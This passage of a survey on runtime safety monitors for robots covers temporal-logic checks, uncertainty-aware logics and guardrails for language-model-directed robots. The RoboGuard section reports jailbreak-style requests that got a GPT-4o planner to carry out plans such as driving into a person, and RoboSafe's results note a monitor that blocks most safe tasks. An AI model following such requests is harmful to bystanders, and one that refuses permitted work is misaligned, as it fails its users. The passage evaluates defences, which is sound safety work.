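These checks don't need correct answers to compare against, so they can run while the robot is working. They can also find mistakes in the data that engineers use as correct answers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the vanishing formula to KITTI, a widely used collection of street recordings, to check which cars were labelled "largely occluded". They found inconsistent labels in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and flagged three.

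Other formulas concern an object's class. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not settle on one class and so could not predict the person's path. They formalise the requirement that a new object must receive a class within 1 s and keep it. In a six-frame KITTI example, a cyclist's class changes to pedestrian in the third frame, which violates this requirement.

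The formulas depend on the IDs that the tracker assigns. In the same six frames, ID 3 belongs to one pedestrian in the first frame and to another in the second. A formula that compares only IDs would not detect that the first pedestrian had disappeared. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects by overlapping boxes instead, which makes the formulas longer and requires a fast enough camera.

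Computing time also limits how many objects a formula can compare. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon in a driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping into the street. A check took 0.014 ms per frame with five objects in view and about 0.5 ms with ten. That is fast enough for rule B, but the time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a formula mentions together. They did not measure how many detection errors the checks found.

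Checks of this kind miss consistent mistakes. If the detector labels the scissors as a spoon in every frame, no object vanishes, jumps or changes class.

### Logics that carry uncertainty

All these logics reduce each predicate to true or false, so a detection at 51% confidence can count as much as one at 99%. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) uses a logic that represents this doubt in the formula. Subjective LTL gives each predicate three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, belief that it is false (disbelief), and uncertainty.

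The numbers can come from counting evidence. With r observations for a predicate and s against it, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). An expected probability follows by adding half of the uncertainty to the belief. For "the gripper holds a sharp object", this gives:

| Frames for | Frames against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
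|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The first two rows have the same ordinary probability, although they call for different responses. In the first, the robot should look for evidence, whereas in the second it already has plenty of conflicting evidence.

The operators "always" and "eventually" then combine the evidence from successive moments, using a method the user chooses. In one test, a simulated agent was confident that its situation was safe, except when its confidence dropped briefly, as it might after a misclassification. The rule "always safe" required a belief of at least 0.8. With two of the methods, the steady confidence before the drop outweighed it and the rule held. With a third, called consensus and compromise, the drop caused a violation.

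Herd and colleagues regard this choice as a way to adapt a rule to how critical it is. But a bad frame can cause the same drop in confidence as a person who really did reach past the scissors for a moment, so a method that tolerates one also tolerates the other. The choice also affects speed. In a second test, belief in an obstacle ahead grew slowly, and the method that simply adds up evidence was the last to cross the threshold, at step 55 of 80.

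Counting frames also understates the uncertainty when the same error persists across frames. A hundred frames with the same reflection reduce the calculated uncertainty to 2%, although they contain little more information than one frame. Subjective LTL offers other methods for dependent evidence, but the user has to know that the evidence is dependent. The logic also does not yet have an "until" operator, and so far Herd and colleagues have tested it only on artificial data.

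### Comparing the scene with reference images

Every approach described so far needs a detector or classifier trained to recognise the relevant concepts. If the arm starts to handle hot drinks, somebody has to train a new detector or classifier. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), by Kapoor and colleagues, needs only some pictures of the new condition.

A pretrained vision model, the encoder, turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Images with similar content tend to get similar lists. An ETL predicate consists of a set of reference images, a way to measure the distance between two embeddings, and a threshold ε. To evaluate "the gripper holds a sharp object", the monitor does the following:

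1. Compute the embedding z of the current camera image.
2. Measure its distance to the embedding of each reference image, such as pictures of the gripper holding scissors, a knife and a scalpel.
3. Keep the smallest distance, δ(z).
4. Count the predicate as true if δ(z) ≤ ε.

The approach works better for conditions like "holds a sharp object" than for ones like "at least 0.5 m away", because the distance between two embeddings has no fixed relation to a distance in metres.

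#### Choosing the threshold

A low distance threshold misses scissors that look unlike those in the reference images, and a high one also accepts spoons. Kapoor and colleagues propose two ways to choose the threshold, both based on recordings in which the correct answer for each frame is known. One is to try every distance that occurs in the recordings as the threshold and keep the one with the highest F1 score.

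The other uses conformal prediction to limit missed detections. For each recording, the program takes the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate is true, which comes from the frame that is hardest to recognise. It sorts these distances from smallest to largest and uses one near the top as the threshold, the 18th of 19 for a 90% guarantee. In a new run under the same conditions, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of recognising every frame in which the predicate is true.

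The guarantee doesn't limit false detections. In a simple simulation of a car that had to reach a goal, this threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. An engineer also has to apply the guarantee to the right predicate. For rule C, a guarantee for "sharp" makes sense because missing a sharp object is dangerous. But a guarantee against missing moments when people are far away would make the monitor report "far away" too often, so the engineer should calibrate "near" instead.

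#### Results in simulation

Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two anomaly detectors that also work on embeddings. PCA-kmeans groups images from successful runs and measures how far a new image is from the nearest group. LogpZO estimates how likely an image would be in a successful run. The table gives F1 scores for three simulated tasks:

| Task | ETL, threshold with best F1 | ETL, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
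|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Mean | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL's lead over logpZO is small and disappears with the safer threshold. The task was also harder for the anomaly detectors, because they had no example images of the condition to be detected.

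#### Results on real recordings

For a test on a real robot arm, Kapoor and colleagues used DROID, a large collection of recordings in which people demonstrate tasks. The monitor had to recognise the phases of a task, such as moving a tap and then a spoon. ETL's mean F1 was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. ETL got the order of the phases right in four cases, and Qwen2-VL-2B in two.

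These means come from only five recordings, and Qwen2-VL-2B had the higher F1 on one of them. Qwen2-VL-2B is also a weak baseline, since it dates from 2024 and has about two billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models. ETL, by contrast, used an encoder trained on DROID itself. The comparison shows that a well-matched encoder can beat a small general model, but it gives little evidence of how ETL would compare with a vision-language model from 2026.

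A larger test in the paper's appendix, on 15 recordings in which the gripper picks something up and later lets go, gave less favourable results. The F1 score was 0.666 for "holds an object" and 0.258 for "has released the object", where recall was 1.000 and precision was 0.162. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper looks much the same before grasping an object as after releasing one.

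They add that the monitor still found the correct order, holding and then releasing, in every recording. This is not an achievement, because the monitor would find a "release" after any grasp. Its answer for "released" was correct in only 16% of frames, yet it missed no real release, so it counted the predicate as true almost all the time. A monitor for rule A that used such a predicate would raise an alarm on nearly every carry.

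### Predicting scores instead of true or false

The image-based monitors of Hoxha and colleagues estimate robustness scores, so they preserve the margin by which a condition holds or fails. The semantic-basis monitor estimates one score for each building block, such as "the way ahead has been clear for the last five steps" or "the way ahead was clear at some point in the last five steps". In their tests, seven predicates, five time windows and the operators "always" and "eventually" give 70 blocks. They prove that, if the calculations must never enlarge an error, computing the scores of all formulas that combine these blocks with "and" and "or" takes at least as many numbers as there are blocks.

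#### Why one calibration is enough

The monitor subtracts an error bound from each block's score to guarantee the results. Suppose a model predicts 0.30 m for "the scissors stayed far enough from people for the last second" and 0.18 m for "the arm stayed inside its work area for the last second", and the error bound for both is 0.12 m. The certified scores are then 0.18 m and 0.06 m. The condition that both hold scores at least 0.06 m, and the condition that at least one holds scores at least 0.18 m, because the minimum or maximum of the lower bounds is a lower bound on the minimum or maximum of the true scores.

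If all the blocks' bounds hold at once, the certified score of every formula made of those blocks is also correct. Calibration therefore scales the blocks' errors, because some blocks are harder to predict, then takes only the largest error from each held-out run and ranks these errors across the runs. A new formula made of the same blocks needs no new calibration.

The bound allows for errors in blocks that a particular formula doesn't use, so it is larger than necessary for that formula. For their results tables, Hoxha and colleagues recalculated it for each formula from the stored errors. This takes no new data and hardly any time, but the guarantee then covers only one formula at a time. The published bounds are no larger than those that would cover all formulas together.

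The choice of blocks also limits what an operator can write later. Rule C requires that at every moment either the gripper is not holding a sharp object or people are far away. No combination of "always not sharp" and "always far" expresses this, since a run can satisfy rule C even if the arm holds scissors in one half and is near people only in the other. An engineer would have to make rule C its own block before training.

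#### The rolling monitor

A second design, the rolling monitor, estimates only the current score of each predicate, so it outputs seven numbers instead of 70. It stores these estimates and computes formulas from them, so it could handle rule C without a special block. Its task is also easier to learn. But a formula about the last 17 steps uses 17 estimates, and the bound must allow for the worst of them.

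Hoxha and colleagues compared the two on a simulated crossroads, where a robot drives past three pedestrians and the monitor receives small images from above. The rule was that the way ahead had been clear for a certain number of steps, which was true almost throughout:

| Steps looked back | Semantic-basis bound | Rolling bound | Certified by semantic-basis | Certified by rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
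| 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 87.4% | 60.0% |

The rolling monitor's bound is smaller than the semantic basis's for the shortest window but four times as large for the longest. The rolling monitor therefore suits rules about one moment or a short deadline, such as rule B, and the semantic basis suits rules about a long period.

### How a 90% guarantee can miss a third of the violations

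Both monitors were also tested on 567 recorded Waymo drives, each 8.8 s long. Hoxha and colleagues generated the images from the recorded positions of the road users instead of using the cars' camera footage, so the test contains none of the reflections and hidden objects that make grounding difficult.

Their results include a "false-positive rate", which for one safety-critical rule is 31.9% with the semantic-basis monitor. In most reports on monitors, a false positive is a false alarm. Here, "positive" means that the monitor certified a moment as safe, so the number is the share of unsafe moments that it certified as safe. The paper's other figures for this rule confirm this reading. In 10,000 moments with the same proportions, there would be:

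| | Certified safe | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really safe | 8,372 | 1,228 | 9,600 |
| Really unsafe | 128 | 272 | 400 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The monitor wrongly certified 128 of the 400 unsafe moments (32%) as safe. This doesn't violate its guarantee, which is that at a random moment in a new drive, the true score is at least as high as the certified one with a probability of 90%. The guarantee allows errors at up to 10% of all moments, and the 128 wrong certificates make up only 1.3%. Since only 4% of moments were unsafe, a monitor could certify every unsafe moment as safe and still meet the guarantee. The same problem arose with the running children in the earlier example of the arm, and here it appears in real traffic data.

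Hoxha and colleagues rate the semantic-basis monitor higher on the Waymo drives under this guarantee because its bounds are smaller and it certifies more moments. For this rule, it certified 85.0% of moments, while the rolling monitor certified 71.9%. But the rolling monitor wrongly certified only 10.4% of the unsafe moments. If a missed violation can injure someone, the rolling monitor is the better choice here, despite its larger bound.

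With the stricter guarantee, which covers the entire drive, neither monitor certified any unsafe moment in the tests. But the semantic-basis monitor certified only 52.0% of moments instead of 85.0%. A robot that stopped whenever its monitor could not certify safety would stand still almost half the time, although only 4% of moments were unsafe. The certified share fell from 32.6% to 4.3% for a rule that was true 62% of the time, and from 2.6% to zero for a combination of three safety-critical rules.

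A separate 90% guarantee for unsafe moments, like the one Cairoli and colleagues describe, would also rule out a miss rate of 32%. Establishing it requires enough held-out drives that contain a violation, and these take longer to collect when the robot breaks the rules less often.

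## Checking robots that are directed by language models

The arm in the running example always does the same job, so engineers could write its three rules with that job in mind. Some newer robots take requests in everyday language, such as "tidy the table". A language model then generates the steps, usually as text or as commands like grasp(scissors). A vision-language-action model instead turns the request and the camera images into movements without a written plan.

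Both kinds of robot make it harder to write rules in advance. Nobody can list every possible request, and whether an action is safe often depends on the surroundings. *RoboSafe* (2025), which presents a monitor for household robots, gives the example of a microwave, which is safe to switch on with food inside but dangerous with a metal fork. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that a delivery robot should avoid construction sites, while a robot helping disaster victims may have to ignore that restriction.

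### From the request to the movement

Suppose someone tells the arm to put the scissors in the box while a colleague is standing beside the table. A monitor could check rule C at four points:

| What the monitor checks | In this example | Rule C |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Put the scissors in the box" | no problem visible |
| Plan | grasp(scissors), move_to(box), release() | no problem visible |
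| Next action | move_to(box), with the colleague 0.8 m from the scissors | no problem visible |
| Movement | the scissors swing past the colleague at 0.4 m | violated |

A monitor can detect the violation only from the movement, because the plan names a destination and leaves the path to the motion software. Checking earlier is still worthwhile because it leaves more time to prevent a violation, even though the monitor has less information. It can refuse a request to hurt someone before the arm moves, and it can detect from the text of a plan that the arm would release an object before reaching the box, which breaks rule A.

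### Ferrando's proposal

Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that runtime verification and language models can make up for each other's weaknesses. Engineers cannot prove in advance that a language model will behave safely, because its inner workings are opaque, its answers vary and its developers keep changing it. A monitor can still check the commands the model sends to a robot, because it needs only the model's outputs. Language models are good at translating ordinary language and recognising patterns, which could make monitors easier to build and help them predict what will happen next.

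Ferrando therefore gives language models three roles: they are components that a monitor supervises, they translate written requirements into formulas, and they suggest how a run is likely to continue. For example, a model trained on driving records might predict that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian is near a crossing, and a predictive monitor could use this to estimate the chance of a violation. If the suggestions are unreliable, the monitor discards them and goes back to checking only what has happened, so that, Ferrando writes, "correctness is never compromised".

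That is too optimistic, for two reasons. If the language model mistranslated the rule, going back to ordinary monitoring doesn't help, because ordinary monitoring uses the same formula. The monitor also has to detect that a suggestion is unreliable, and a wrong one can look plausible. For example, Ferrando suggests that a model could predict that certain actions will not happen again, so that the monitor can reach a verdict sooner. If the model wrongly predicts that the arm has finished grasping objects, the monitor could report a final "satisfied" for rule A just before the arm picks up another object and drops it.

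The danger is smaller if suggestions can only add warnings and never decide a verdict. Wrong warnings still do harm, as with the arm that stops abruptly and spills boiling water. Ferrando's paper is a proposal without experiments, and it lists trust, speed, robustness and accountability among the open problems. Safety standards for cars and aircraft would also have to allow evidence that monitors collect during operation.

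### RoboGuard: fitting general rules to the scene

RoboGuard, the system of Ravichandran and colleagues, starts from rules as general as "do not physically harm anyone" and works out what they require in the robot's current surroundings:

1. Before the robot starts work, engineers enter the general rules and a description of the robot's commands.
2. During operation, the robot maintains a map of the places and objects it has detected.
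3. A language model goes through the rules one by one, explains what each means in this scene and writes an LTL formula. If the map contains a person, one formula may be G ¬goto(person_1).
4. A program joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result into an automaton.
5. The automaton reads the planned steps. If it ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, the program returns the safety formula in place of the plan.

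The language model in step 3 is given the rules and the map but not the user's request, so a manipulative request cannot make it ignore a rule. The last two steps involve no learning, and a plan that breaks the formulas cannot pass them. However, the algorithm accepts or replaces the whole plan, so if one step out of ten is forbidden, the nine harmless steps are discarded too.

The guarantee also covers only what the formulas express. In one of the paper's examples, the language model generates an explanation that the robot must not block a doorway and so must leave it "immediately". But the formula it generates, G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)), sets no deadline for leaving. NeuroSTAR's formula for pulling over for an ambulance has the same flaw.

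#### Trials with unsafe requests

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulated offices and an outdoor office park, on a robot whose planner used GPT-4o. They asked the robot to do harmful things, such as driving into a person or blocking an emergency exit. The planner refused nearly all of these requests when they were plainly worded, so the harder tests used requests designed to get past its safeguards. With the most effective of these, the robot carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the safe tasks.

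When the requests were tailored to RoboGuard using full knowledge of its internal state, 5.2% succeeded. Removing the written explanations in step 3 raised the share of unsafe plans that got through in the office building from 4.3% to 12.8%.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 unsafe requests in the hardest category, all of which had succeeded without it. The requests were seven harmful goals, each worded five ways, so they were less varied than 35 different goals would have been.

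One of these runs shows how much RoboGuard depends on its map. The robot's task was to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no formula about people and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, a new formula blocked the approach. If the robot had not detected the person, RoboGuard would have had no such formula. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate, current map, and that LTL may be the wrong language where continuous movement matters. For example, a formula that forbids going to a person does not stop the arm from carrying scissors past one.

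### RoboSafe: checking the next action and the recent ones

RoboSafe has a vision-language model write its conditions as short pieces of Python code, which an ordinary interpreter then runs. It combines two checks.

The forward check looks for dangers in the next action. The model lists the visible objects with properties such as "sharp" and retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier situations. It uses these cases to write conditions for the present scene, for example that the held object must not be a knife, a fork or a hammer. If the code that checks these conditions finds a danger, RoboSafe blocks the action. The memory starts with eight examples and grows as the robot works.

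The backward check looks for dangers that arise from a sequence of actions. Before the robot starts, the model derives rules of three types from the request:

- **Prerequisite:** one action must come before another, such as taking the fork out before switching on the microwave.
- **Obligation:** one action must follow another within a certain number of steps, such as switching off the stove within two steps of switching it on.
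- **Adjacency:** one action must follow another immediately.

If the robot breaks one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and returns to the original plan. Rule A would fit the first type. Rule B resembles the second, but a step can take a tenth of a second or ten seconds, so a limit counted in steps cannot replace rule B's half-second limit.

#### Results in simulated homes

*RoboSafe* tests the monitor with three robot planners based on GPT-4o on SafeAgentBench, a collection of safe and unsafe household tasks. The table gives averages over the planners. "Long tasks" are tasks whose safety depends on the order or timing of the steps.

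| Monitor | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| Poex (safety rules in the planner's instructions) | 74.9% | 39.1% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec (rules written by people) | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| GuardAgent (designed for software agents) | 54.2% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| ThinkSafe (a model judges each action) | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
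| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

The paper's headline 36.8% reduction in risk matches the fall from ThinkSafe's 7.56% to RoboSafe's 4.78%, which is less than three percentage points. With one of the three planners, ThinkSafe let slightly fewer unsafe tasks through than RoboSafe. The more important difference is that ThinkSafe achieves its low rate by blocking most safe tasks as well, whereas RoboSafe lets the robot complete nearly as many of them as it does without a monitor.

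RoboSafe did much better than the others on long tasks, but almost two thirds of those tasks still had no safe plan. Its eight starting examples came from the same benchmark, although GuardAgent also received eight. RoboSafe could find a home with unfamiliar hazards harder.

The physical trial of RoboSafe consisted of only two tasks on a myCobot, a six-jointed desktop arm. One task involved swinging a knife around, and the other involved dropping a wooden cube on a person lying below. In both cases, RoboSafe stopped the arm after the arm had picked up the object. The trial shows that the system can run on hardware, but two cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

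RoboSafe's code can only test what the vision-language model has recognised. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026), a test with 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint, found that such models miss specific hazards when used as safety monitors and can misjudge scenes that contain misleading visual cues.

### SENTINEL: when a safe plan leads to an unsafe movement

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often robots directed by language models break safety rules at three levels. At the level of meaning, it checks whether the model can translate a rule into an equivalent LTL formula. At the plan level, it checks the planned steps against the correct formulas. At the trajectory level, it runs the robot in a simulator and checks what it does.

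A language model may choose different actions each time it is given the same task, so one method runs every task five times. It then merges runs that begin in the same way into a tree and checks the tree with computation tree logic (CTL), which adds "on every branch" and "on some branch" to the temporal operators. Merging saves time because the shared beginnings are checked only once. For 100 runs, the check took 0.8 s on the tree and 18 s on the separate runs. But the tree contains only the runs that took place, so the check can miss violations. If a robot breaks a rule in one run out of five on average, five independent runs will contain no violation about a third of the time.

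| Model | Plans without a violation | Runs without a violation | Runs that were safe and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

The plans and the runs come from different simulators and different tasks, so movement explains only part of the gap between the first two columns. Still, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the safest plans but broke a rule in almost two thirds of its runs, so the plan is a poor predictor of what the robot will do.

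A high safety rate can also mean that a robot achieves little. Gemma-3-27B, which chose its actions based on camera images, had no violations in 87.6% of its runs on long tasks but completed only 4.8% of them.

#### A lit candle and a towel

One group of tasks in *SENTINEL* involves a rule much like rule C. The robot has to pick up a lit candle in a bathroom and put it down somewhere else without bringing it within 0.5 m of anything flammable. A plan to pick up the candle, go to the shelf and put it down can look harmless and still break this rule, because the software that plans the robot's route doesn't account for fire and takes the candle past a towel. In 100 runs of 20 such tasks, a robot directed by GPT-5 never completed the task without breaking a rule.

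Zhan and colleagues tried a simple safeguard that puts the candle out whenever a nearby flammable object comes into view. It worked in the scene with the towel but failed in most tasks. The camera often pointed away from the nearest flammable object, and the robot broke other rules, for example by bumping into open doors. The safeguard would also defeat the purpose of a task that needs the candle for light.

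#### What helps

Giving the language models the rules as formulas raised GPT-5's share of safe runs from 40.3% to 53.6%, but the three other models improved by less than seven percentage points and completed fewer tasks safely than before.

Showing the model its actual violations worked better. Claude Opus 4.7 received the counterexamples that the formulas had identified and could revise its actions up to three times. Its share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points, about twice the gain from a language model's criticism.

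Zhan and colleagues also had a real Franka arm heat food in a microwave that already contained a metal can. The arm followed a plan that the check had rejected in simulation, and it broke the same rule. This is expected when the error is in the plan, since the real and simulated arms follow the same steps. The test does not show that simulated distances match real ones. SENTINEL also cannot yet check rule B, because its simulators do not keep time accurately enough for deadlines.

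### Correcting a movement while the model generates it

A vision-language-action model may give a monitor no plan to read, but some of these models produce several future actions at once. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, use this to prevent collisions. Their method works with π0.5, a model that starts with ten random actions and refines them in ten rounds. After each round, a program does the following:

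1. It calculates where the gripper would be after each of the ten actions.
2. At each position, it calculates how much clearance would remain between the gripper and each obstacle, beyond a safety margin of 1 cm.
3. It requires each action to leave at least a tenth of the previous clearance. From 10 cm, the next action must leave at least 1 cm, and the one after that at least 0.1 cm. The gripper can therefore approach the margin but never cross it.
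4. If the draft breaks this condition, the program finds the smallest change to the actions that satisfies it.
5. The model continues refining the corrected draft.

The clearance is a barrier function, although here positive numbers are safe. An earlier method, *VLSA*, also uses barrier functions, but it corrects only the next action, after the model has finished generating it. The gripper may then be so close to an obstacle that it needs a large correction, which can leave the robot in a position from which the model no longer knows how to continue. English and colleagues compared the two in simulation:

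| Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| VLSA | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| Correction during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

Most of the benefit is in completing tasks, especially long ones. Collisions still occurred in about one run in six. The program models only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can hit something even when the gripper stays clear, and the simplified shapes sometimes leave too little clearance. The simulator also supplied the exact positions of the obstacles.

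To enforce rule C this way, an engineer would have to add the scissors to the gripper's shape and increase the margin around people to 0.5 m. The program would also need to locate people from camera images. It treats obstacles as stationary during the ten actions, so it would need to predict people's movements too.

### Verdicts about a scene that has changed

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) names slow perception as one cause of dangerous errors by household robots. A vision-language model that takes 0.5 s to answer describes the scene as it was half a second earlier, and someone walking at 2 m/s moves a metre in that time.

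Published timings do not always show whether a monitor is fast enough. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 s with the monitor and 0.13 s without it. This is surprisingly fast for a system that queries Gemini 2.5 Flash about every action, so the figure probably leaves out much of the model's response time. Ravichandran and colleagues measure RoboGuard's overhead mainly by the amount of text it processes, which does not show how long the robot has to wait.

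Suppose the arm is carrying scissors when something appears next to it, and a vision-language model has to classify the new object as a person or a cardboard box. The arm must stay at least 0.5 m from a person and 0.1 m from a box. If the arm always keeps the larger distance, a forgotten box can block it all day. If the distance depends on the model's latest classification, the arm may pass at 0.1 m even though someone has reached across the table since the camera took the picture.

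A compromise is to let the required distance grow as the verdict gets older. After the answer "box", the monitor could assume a 10% chance that the object is a person and let this rise towards a cautious 80%. With a time constant of one second, the chance at age *t* (in seconds) is 0.8 − 0.7 × e⁻ᵗ, and the required distance is 0.1 m plus 0.4 m times that chance:

| Age of the verdict | Assumed chance of a person | Required distance |
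|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10% | 0.14 m |
| 0.5 s | 38% | 0.25 m |
| 1 s | 54% | 0.32 m |
| 2 s | 71% | 0.38 m |
| 5 s | 80% | 0.42 m |

A new verdict of "box" reduces the distance again, so a box that stays put does not block the arm permanently.

The monitor must count a verdict's age from the moment the camera took the image. If the model needs 0.5 s to produce a verdict, even its newest one requires 0.25 m. A monitor that started counting when the verdict arrived would allow 0.14 m.

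The cautious value also matters. With 80%, the distance never reaches 0.42 m after a verdict of "box", and it would shrink towards 0.42 m after a verdict of "person", which breaks rule C. With 100%, an old verdict of either kind leads to the full 0.5 m. Even then, the arm can come too close to someone who arrives just after a verdict of "box", so the method reduces the risk but does not remove it.

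How quickly a verdict becomes outdated depends on what it describes. The scissors stay sharp while the arm holds them, and a gripper sensor immediately detects when the gripper opens, so a slow model can judge sharpness once per grasp. Whether a person is within 0.5 m can change in a fraction of a second, so this predicate needs a fast distance sensor, and the arm should not wait for a language model before stopping.

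## Whether combined monitors detect violations in finer detail

If a monitor reports only "unsafe" when the arm breaks rule C, the operator has to search the recording for the cause. A neurosymbolic monitor could also report that the gripper was holding scissors and that a person was too close. The extra detail helps only if it is correct and the monitor still catches as many violations as a simpler one.

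### Five kinds of detail

A monitor can give detail about which rule the robot broke, which condition within the rule mattered, which objects were involved, when it happened and how severe it was. Suppose two people are standing at the table, and 2.0 s into the run the scissors come within 0.4 m of the person on the left. Four kinds of monitor might produce these outputs:

| Monitor | Possible output at 2.0 s | What it lacks |
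|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe classifier | unsafe (0.94) | rule, condition, objects, severity |
| Vision-language model | "Unsafe: the arm is holding scissors too close to the person on the left" | a measured distance, and any guarantee that the explanation matches the verdict |
| Formula over exact positions | rule C violated; scissors, left person; −0.10 m | nothing, but it needs a simulator or near-perfect sensors |
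| Neurosymbolic monitor | rule C violated; gripper holds scissors (0.81), left person is near (0.90) | severity, unless a component measures distance |

In the table, −0.10 m is a margin, which measures how badly the arm broke the rule. The values 0.94, 0.81 and 0.90 are model confidences. They don't measure how serious a breach is, since a model can assign 94% confidence to a breach of one centimetre. The image-based monitors of Hoxha and colleagues do estimate margins, because their training data contain them.

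A vision-language model can offer all five kinds of detail without any engineering, but its explanation may be wrong even when its verdict is right. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a model that had to judge whether a robot had closed the lids of a box. The model was not shown the box with its lids open or the robot's actions, so it could not identify the lids. When the time limit passed, it still reported a failure and gave the unfolded lids as a reason.

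For rule C, naming the conditions adds little to naming the rule, since every violation involves a sharp object and a person nearby. It still helps an operator recognise a false alarm, for example when a spoon has been mistaken for scissors. Naming the conditions is more useful for rules that a robot can break in several ways, such as the drone rule that allows a parachute release only if four conditions hold.

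### The argument for combining them

The case for a neurosymbolic monitor goes like this:

1. Safety rules consist of simpler conditions joined by words such as "and", "unless" and "until".
2. A learned model judges a single condition more reliably than a whole rule.
3. Logic combines the answers without adding errors.
4. The monitor can therefore name the conditions behind a violation and be at least as accurate as a model that judges the whole rule.

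Splitting a rule into separate conditions may not improve detection if each condition is only slightly easier to judge than the whole rule. Suppose a robot breaks a rule only when four conditions hold together, and a model recognises each of them 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it recognises all four in 81% of violations. A classifier that catches 85% of violations without splitting the rule would do better. To match it, the model would have to recognise each condition 96% of the time.

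The argument therefore needs experimental testing. Two systems from 2026 provide most of the evidence. NEUPRO applies fairly simple rules to pictures of a real robot, while GUARDEN applies long legal rules, but not to robots.

### Learning conditions from verdicts on whole rules

Training a separate classifier for every condition requires someone to label every condition in every image, for every object and pair of objects. Ye and colleagues designed NEUPRO to learn mostly from labels for whole rules, such as "this image breaks rule C". Training repeats these steps:

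1. An object detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects that the rule mentions.
2. A small neural network gives each condition its degree of truth, and the symbolic part multiplies the degrees. If several objects could break the rule, it combines their results with a smooth version of "take the highest".
3. The program compares the result with the label and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

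Suppose an image is labelled "rule C broken", and the network gives "the gripper holds a sharp object" 0.9 and "a person is near" 0.3. The product is 0.27, but it should be close to 1. Raising the 0.3 by 0.01 would increase the product by 0.009, while raising the 0.9 by 0.01 would increase it by only 0.003. The training signal is therefore three times as strong for "a person is near", which is probably the condition the network got wrong.

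An image with the label "rule C kept" is less informative. If both degrees are 0.9, at least one is too high, but the label doesn't show which, so training lowers both equally. Other images are needed to tell which one is wrong, such as one in which the arm holds a towel next to a person. If the training images never separate two conditions, the network could learn a wrong meaning for each and still judge the whole rule correctly. Testing only the verdicts would then miss the errors in the explanations.

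#### How accurate the verdicts are

Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on REASON, their own collection of images of a real robot. The seven tasks in REASON include holding an object above a laptop, close to a person or pointed at a person. The table gives the share of correct safe/unsafe verdicts. The middle column shows averages calculated from the individual task scores.

| Method | Average over seven tasks | All tasks together |
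|---|---|---|
| NEUPRO | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| A separate classifier for each task | 0.91 | not applicable |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with the rules in its instructions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 4B | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The gap between 0.92 and 0.55 is large, but the two vision-language models are small and, unlike NEUPRO, were not trained on REASON. The separate classifiers are a fairer comparison because they were trained on the same kind of images. They scored within 0.04 of NEUPRO on four of the seven tasks, and their average is almost the same as NEUPRO's score for all tasks together. These classifiers output only "safe" or "unsafe", so NEUPRO's more detailed output did not reduce accuracy on REASON. One NEUPRO model can also cover all seven tasks, and a new rule can reuse conditions the model has already learned.

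Another test kept the spatial arrangement the same and changed the object. A cup above a laptop is dangerous and a towel is not. The table again gives the share of correct verdicts:

| Method | Hard object above laptop | Soft object above laptop | Sharp object near person | Blunt object near person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUPRO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
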